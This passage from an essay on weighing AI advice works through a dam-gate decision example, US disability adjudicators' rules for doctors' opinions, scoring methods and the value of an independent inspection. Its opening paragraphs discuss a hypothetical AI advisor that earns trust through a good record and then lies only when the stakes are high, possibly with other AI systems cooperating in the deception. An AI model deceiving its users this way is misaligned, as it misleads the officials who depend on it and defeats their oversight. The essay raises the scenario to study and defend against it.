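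The essay answers several objections. Slow adoption won't protect governments, because they are already adopting AI. People are stubborn about beliefs that suit them, but believing a consistently useful advisor also suits them, and officials who distrust it may fall behind rivals who don't. Other people or AI systems might expose the lie, but they would need a reason to do so and a way to reach the politician.

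This scenario is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes that training has failed to make the AI honest, and in places that different systems cooperate to deceive people. It isn't evidence that any existing system behaves this way. But it is right that a good record can't rule out an advisor that lies only when the stakes are high, and that an advisor with a better record can achieve more by lying.

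Aversion to algorithms offers a little protection against an AI that lies. If people quickly abandon an AI advisor after seeing it make a mistake, each lie puts a lot of its influence at risk, so it can keep that influence only by lying rarely. That makes ordinary advice safer, but it also makes the few lies harder to anticipate. The protection disappears if nobody finds out that a claim was false. The politician's best defence is evidence that the AI didn't select or produce, such as a conversation with the adviser himself.

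### When accepting nearly everything is reasonable

Rejecting advice can also make decisions worse, so it doesn't follow that people should reject more of it. Dietvorst's participants lost money by not trusting a better forecaster, the national security professionals lost accuracy, and most of the bail judges did harm when they used their discretion. The case for preemption rests on the same kind of loss. If an advisor has proved itself on similar questions and the board knows nothing that it doesn't, weighing its advice well should lead the board to accept it routinely, just as an engineer can accept every answer from her calculator without giving up her judgment.

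A high acceptance rate doesn't show that advice has become binding. Suppose two boards each receive 100 reports, of which 95 are right, and each board accepts 98. One board rejects two of the five wrong reports, and the other rejects two right ones. Both have the same acceptance rate, but only the first seems able to reject advice for good reasons.

A utility could find out which kind of board it has by occasionally slipping in a false report about a gate whose condition engineers already know. The board should be able to catch the mistake with an available check, such as reading the maintenance log or asking the caretaker, because accepting a false report that nobody could have faulted would be bad luck rather than over-reliance. Suppose the utility mixes ten false reports with ninety true ones, and the board rejects six of the false reports and three of the true ones. The board is then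 right about 93 of the hundred reports, compared with 90 if it had accepted them all. If the board does accept them all, the advisor is making the decisions, even though the board still has the right to reject its reports.

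## How can the criteria be combined in one decision?

Even a board that can tell good reports from bad ones has to combine several kinds of evidence into one decision. It may have an advisor with a good record, an explanation it can only partly check, and a second AI system that agrees. Officials who decide US disability benefit claims have a similar problem with doctors' opinions, and they follow a federal rule for handling it.

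### How disability adjudicators weigh doctors

People who can't work because of illness or injury can claim benefits from the Social Security Administration. If the agency turns them down, they can eventually ask for a hearing before an adjudicator, who often has to choose between conflicting medical opinions. According to the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, these adjudicators each decided about 540 cases a year between 2009 and 2011.

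For Social Security claims filed before 27 March 2017, adjudicators had to give special weight to the opinion of the claimant's own doctor. Judge Nguyen (2022) explained in *Woods v. Kijakazi* that this "treating-physician rule" grew out of court decisions and that the Social Security Administration formally adopted it in 1991. The agency's *Evaluating opinion evidence for claims filed before March 27, 2017* gave the doctor's opinion "controlling weight" if accepted clinical and laboratory techniques supported it well and it wasn't inconsistent with the other substantial evidence. Under a 1996 agency ruling, adjudicators had to adopt an opinion that had controlling weight.

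The old rule's best justification was that a doctor who has treated someone for years may know things that don't show up in test results. The Social Security Administration replied in *Revisions to Rules Regarding the Evaluation of Medical Evidence* (2017) that fewer patients now have a long relationship with one doctor. According to Nguyen, the agency also worried that doctors might favour their own patients. A doctor who would support any patient's claim is giving slanted advice, however well she knows the patient. NOSSCR, an organisation of claimants' representatives, still defends the old rule in *Historical Development from 1956 to 1978* (2025), arguing that the rule reflected medical reality and basic fairness.

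Under the new rule, set out in the Social Security Administration's *How we consider and articulate medical opinions and prior administrative medical findings* (2022), adjudicators don't defer to any doctor. They must write down how persuasive they find each medical source's opinions and explain how they considered two factors, supportability and consistency. Supportability is how well the doctor's own evidence and explanation support the opinion. Consistency is how well the opinion fits the other evidence in the claim, so it is more like agreement between advisors than one advisor's agreement with itself. Adjudicators also consider the doctor's relationship with the patient, the doctor's specialty and anything else relevant, but they have to explain these other factors only when two differing opinions are equally well supported and equally consistent with the record.

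The agency therefore now bases most of an opinion's weight on its reasons rather than its source. Appeals courts don't redo the weighing, but they must be able to follow it. The Tenth Circuit's *Riley v. Commissioner, SSA* (2025) concerned a man with a severe brain injury. A psychologist wrote that he had only a moderate limitation in remembering simple instructions, and the adjudicator relied on her report to find that he could do jobs such as sorting laundry. But her own tests had put his memory in the first or second percentile. The adjudicator wrote that her findings supported her opinion without discussing what they were, so the court sent the case back.

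Judge Richardson (2025), in *Dawn Drumgold v. Commissioner of Social Security*, upheld a decision to give limited weight to a counsellor who had ticked boxes for serious limitations without explaining why. The adjudicator preferred two consultants who had reviewed the claimant's records and found only moderate limitations. This was fair to the counsellor, who had given no reasoning that anyone could check. But the consultants' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had read many of the same records and both called another examiner's report "an overestimate of the severity" of the claimant's limitations. An adjudicator looking for consistency could easily count them as two independent opinions.

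### Did the new rule help?

The agency expected courts to send back fewer cases under the new rule. The Administrative Conference had found that courts were sending back 45% of cases, and cited mistakes in applying the treating-physician rule in 35% of the cases they sent back.

The results so far are disappointing. The Social Security Administration's *Top 10 Remand Reasons Cited by the Court on Remands to SSA* includes five complaints about the handling of medical opinions in both 2017 and 2025, making up 32.8% of all the reasons courts gave in 2017 and 33.2% in 2025. The most common complaint in 2017 was that an adjudicator had rejected a treating doctor's opinion without explaining why, and in 2025 it was that an adjudicator hadn't explained how well the evidence supported an opinion. The comparison is rough, because these are shares of reasons, not of cases, and the categories changed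 along with the rule. But according to the agency's *Court Remands and New Court Cases Filed*, courts also returned almost as many cases in 2025 (9,457) as in 2019 (9,956).

Nobody can tell from these figures whether adjudicators now decide more claims correctly, because a correct decision can be badly explained. Adjudicators disagreed a lot under the old rule. The Administrative Conference reported that the average adjudicator approved 56% of claims, but individual rates ran from 4% to 98%. Some may have had unusual cases, though probably not unusual enough to explain a range that wide. The new rule doesn't specify how much each factor should count, so two adjudicators can still follow it and reach opposite decisions.

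### Adding up points

The board could try to make its decisions more uniform by using a score sheet. For example, it could rate each report from 0 to 10 on track record, consistency, disclosed reasoning and checkability, and act on any report whose ratings total at least 25.

One way to combine the criteria is to add up the scores and accept any report that gets at least 25. An advisor with a decent record sends ten fluent pages that nobody can check. The report gets 6 for track record, 9 for consistency, 9 for reasoning and 1 for checkability, so it passes with 25. Another report is two blunt lines on where an engineer can find a crack. It gets 6, 6, 3 and 9, and fails with 24. The second report is much more useful, but the first passes because its high score for reasoning offsets its low score for checkability.

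Score sheets also encourage double counting. Suppose the advisor repeats its answer when the board rewords the question, and a second AI system agrees. A score sheet would count these as two separate successes, one for consistency and one for agreement. If the board treated each as a fresh report with a likelihood ratio of 9, the chance of a fault would rise from 32% to 97%. With the ratios from the earlier examples, 1.09 for the repeated answer and about 1.6 for the second system's agreement, it would rise only to 45%. Even that is too high if the same flaw caused both systems' answers.

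Scores for the criteria can be added if they are logarithms of likelihood ratios, since adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the ratios. Fluent reasoning may then score zero, because false reports can be just as fluent.

### Setting conditions first

Another option is to require a report to meet certain conditions before anything else counts in its favour. The treating-physician rule worked partly this way, since an opinion could control the outcome only if it was well supported and free of serious conflict with other evidence. The new rule has a similar element. The Social Security Administration wrote that an opinion without supporting evidence, or inconsistent with other sources, "will not be persuasive regardless of who made" it.

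Conditions stop good writing from making up for a missing check, and an outsider can easily see whether a board has followed them. But they can waste evidence. If the board ignores every AI report until an engineer has confirmed part of it, and no engineer is free before a storm, it will stay at 5% when the report justifies 20% or more. Conditions also turn small differences into large ones. Under the old rule, slightly stronger conflicting evidence could turn an opinion the adjudicator had to adopt into one he could reject.

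A condition does less harm when it applies to only one part of a report. The board could give no credit to the ten pages of reasoning until someone has checked the steps the conclusion depends on, while still weighing the verdict itself by the advisor's record.

### Multiplying likelihood ratios

The third method starts from the odds of a fault, which are 1 to 19 when the chance is 5%, and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence:

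$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times LR_1 \times LR_2 \times \dots$$

Each ratio has to take the earlier evidence into account, as Goldman's formula for agreeing experts does, which prevents double counting.

The track record shows how often the advisor catches faults and raises false alarms. Evidence about its training and its developer's interests changes the estimated chance that its advice is slanted. A check, such as timing how long the gate takes to open, provides a separate likelihood ratio. The advisor's reasoning may add almost no evidence if nobody has checked it.

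This is the best of the three methods in principle, but the board will have to guess some of the numbers, and the formula can make guesses look like measurements. The board can reduce this problem by finding out which guesses would change its decision. To do that, it needs to know how likely a fault must be before it should act.

### When should the board act?

Suppose a severe storm is coming and there is no time to repair the gate. The board can lower the reservoir in advance, which costs 10 million in lost water and power. If it doesn't, and the gate is faulty, the flood will cause 40 million in damage. If *p* is the chance of a fault, doing nothing has an expected cost of 40*p* million, so the board should lower the reservoir when

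$$40p > 10, \quad \text{that is, when } p > 25\%$$

If the board takes the report at face value, the chance of a fault is 32%. Doing nothing would then cost about 12.9 million on average, so the board should lower the reservoir. If it allows for a 10% chance that the report is slanted, the chance of a fault is 20%. Doing nothing would cost about 8 million on average, so it should leave the reservoir alone.

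The calculation assumes that the storm is certain to come, that lowering the reservoir prevents all the damage, and that lowering it costs the same whether or not the gate is faulty. It also assumes that the board cares only about average cost. A utility should act at a lower probability if a 40 million loss would bankrupt it or if a flood might kill people.

The board only has to decide whether the chance of slant is above or below about 4.8%. With the advisor's other error rates unchanged, the chance of a fault is above 25% only if the chance of slant is below that figure. This is still hard to judge, but the board may be able to avoid the question by paying for an inspection.

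### What an inspection is worth

Suppose an engineer who hasn't read the report can inspect the gate before the storm. She correctly identifies 95% of faulty gates and 95% of sound ones, and her mistakes are unrelated to the advisor's.

If the board puts the chance of a fault at 20% in each of 100 cases, we would expect 20 gates to be faulty and 80 to be sound. The engineer reports a fault in 19 of the faulty gates and 4 of the sound ones, so a gate she reports has a 19/23, or 83%, chance of being faulty. She passes the other 77 gates, of which only one is faulty, so the chance of a fault in a gate she passes is about 1%.

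Without an inspection, the board would do nothing in all 100 cases and lose 40 million in 20 of them, an average of 8 million per case. With an inspection, it would lower the reservoir 23 times at 10 million each and suffer one flood costing 40 million, an average of 2.7 million per case. The inspection is therefore worth up to about 5.3 million.

| | Report taken at face value | 10% chance of slant |
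| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a fault before the inspection | 32% | 20% |
| Best choice without an inspection | Lower the reservoir | Leave it alone |
| Chance if the engineer finds a fault | 90% | 83% |
| Chance if she finds none | 2% | 1% |
| Most the inspection is worth | 6.0 million | 5.3 million |

If the inspection costs less than 5.3 million, the board should order it and follow the result, whichever column is right. But the inspection's value depends on the engineer's independence from the advisor. If the same vibration misled them both, and she wrongly found a fault in 24 of the 80 sound gates, her finding would raise the chance of a fault only to 44%. The inspection's value would then fall to 3.3 million.

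Higher stakes can change the decision even when the evidence stays the same. Suppose a town lies below the dam and a flood would cost 100 million. The board should now act when the risk is above 10%, so at 20% it should lower the reservoir if it can't get an inspection. Suspicion of the advisor also matters much less, because the board should act unless the chance of slant is above about 38%. An inspection would be worth up to 6.7 million, mostly because it could save the board from lowering the reservoir when the gate is sound.

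### A procedure for the board

These calculations suggest a short procedure for technical advice:

1. State the claim precisely, and write down how likely it seems before reading the advice.
2. Check what can be checked, starting with whatever would most clearly show that the claim was wrong.
3. Estimate how far the remaining evidence should move that probability, allowing for slant and shared mistakes.
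4. Compare the result with the probability at which acting becomes worthwhile. If a plausible change in the estimate would reverse the decision, consider paying for another check.
5. Record the reasons for accepting or rejecting the advice.

Checking has the most experimental support, from Fok and Weld's review of explanations and Elasky's experiments with critics. The check should be one that a false claim would probably fail, because Recchia's participants seem to have treated support for part of an answer as support for all of it. There is less evidence for writing down an estimate first, and it comes mainly from one study of doctors.

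The arithmetic in the third and fourth steps is sound if its assumptions hold, but a real board might estimate the numbers badly. The five steps still need to be tested together. A utility could try them on old gates and see whether the board makes better decisions with them than without them.

The Social Security rule shows that a large organisation can require written reasons, and that its staff will often fail to give good ones. It doesn't show that writing reasons makes decisions more accurate. A better argument for requiring reasons for both acceptance and rejection starts from Nguyen's point that demanding a fuller explanation from adjudicators who reject certain doctors' opinions inevitably favours those doctors. If board members had to give reasons only for rejecting the AI's advice, accepting it would become the easy choice, and the advice would be a little closer to binding.

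The record for the gate could be brief. The board first put the chance of a fault at 5% and raised it to 20% because of the report. That was still below its 25% threshold for lowering the reservoir, so it paid for an inspection. The inspector reported a fault, which raised the chance to 83%, and the board lowered the reservoir. In about one in six such cases, the gate will turn out to be sound. When engineers open the gate after the storm, the utility can add what they find to the track records of the advisor and the inspector.
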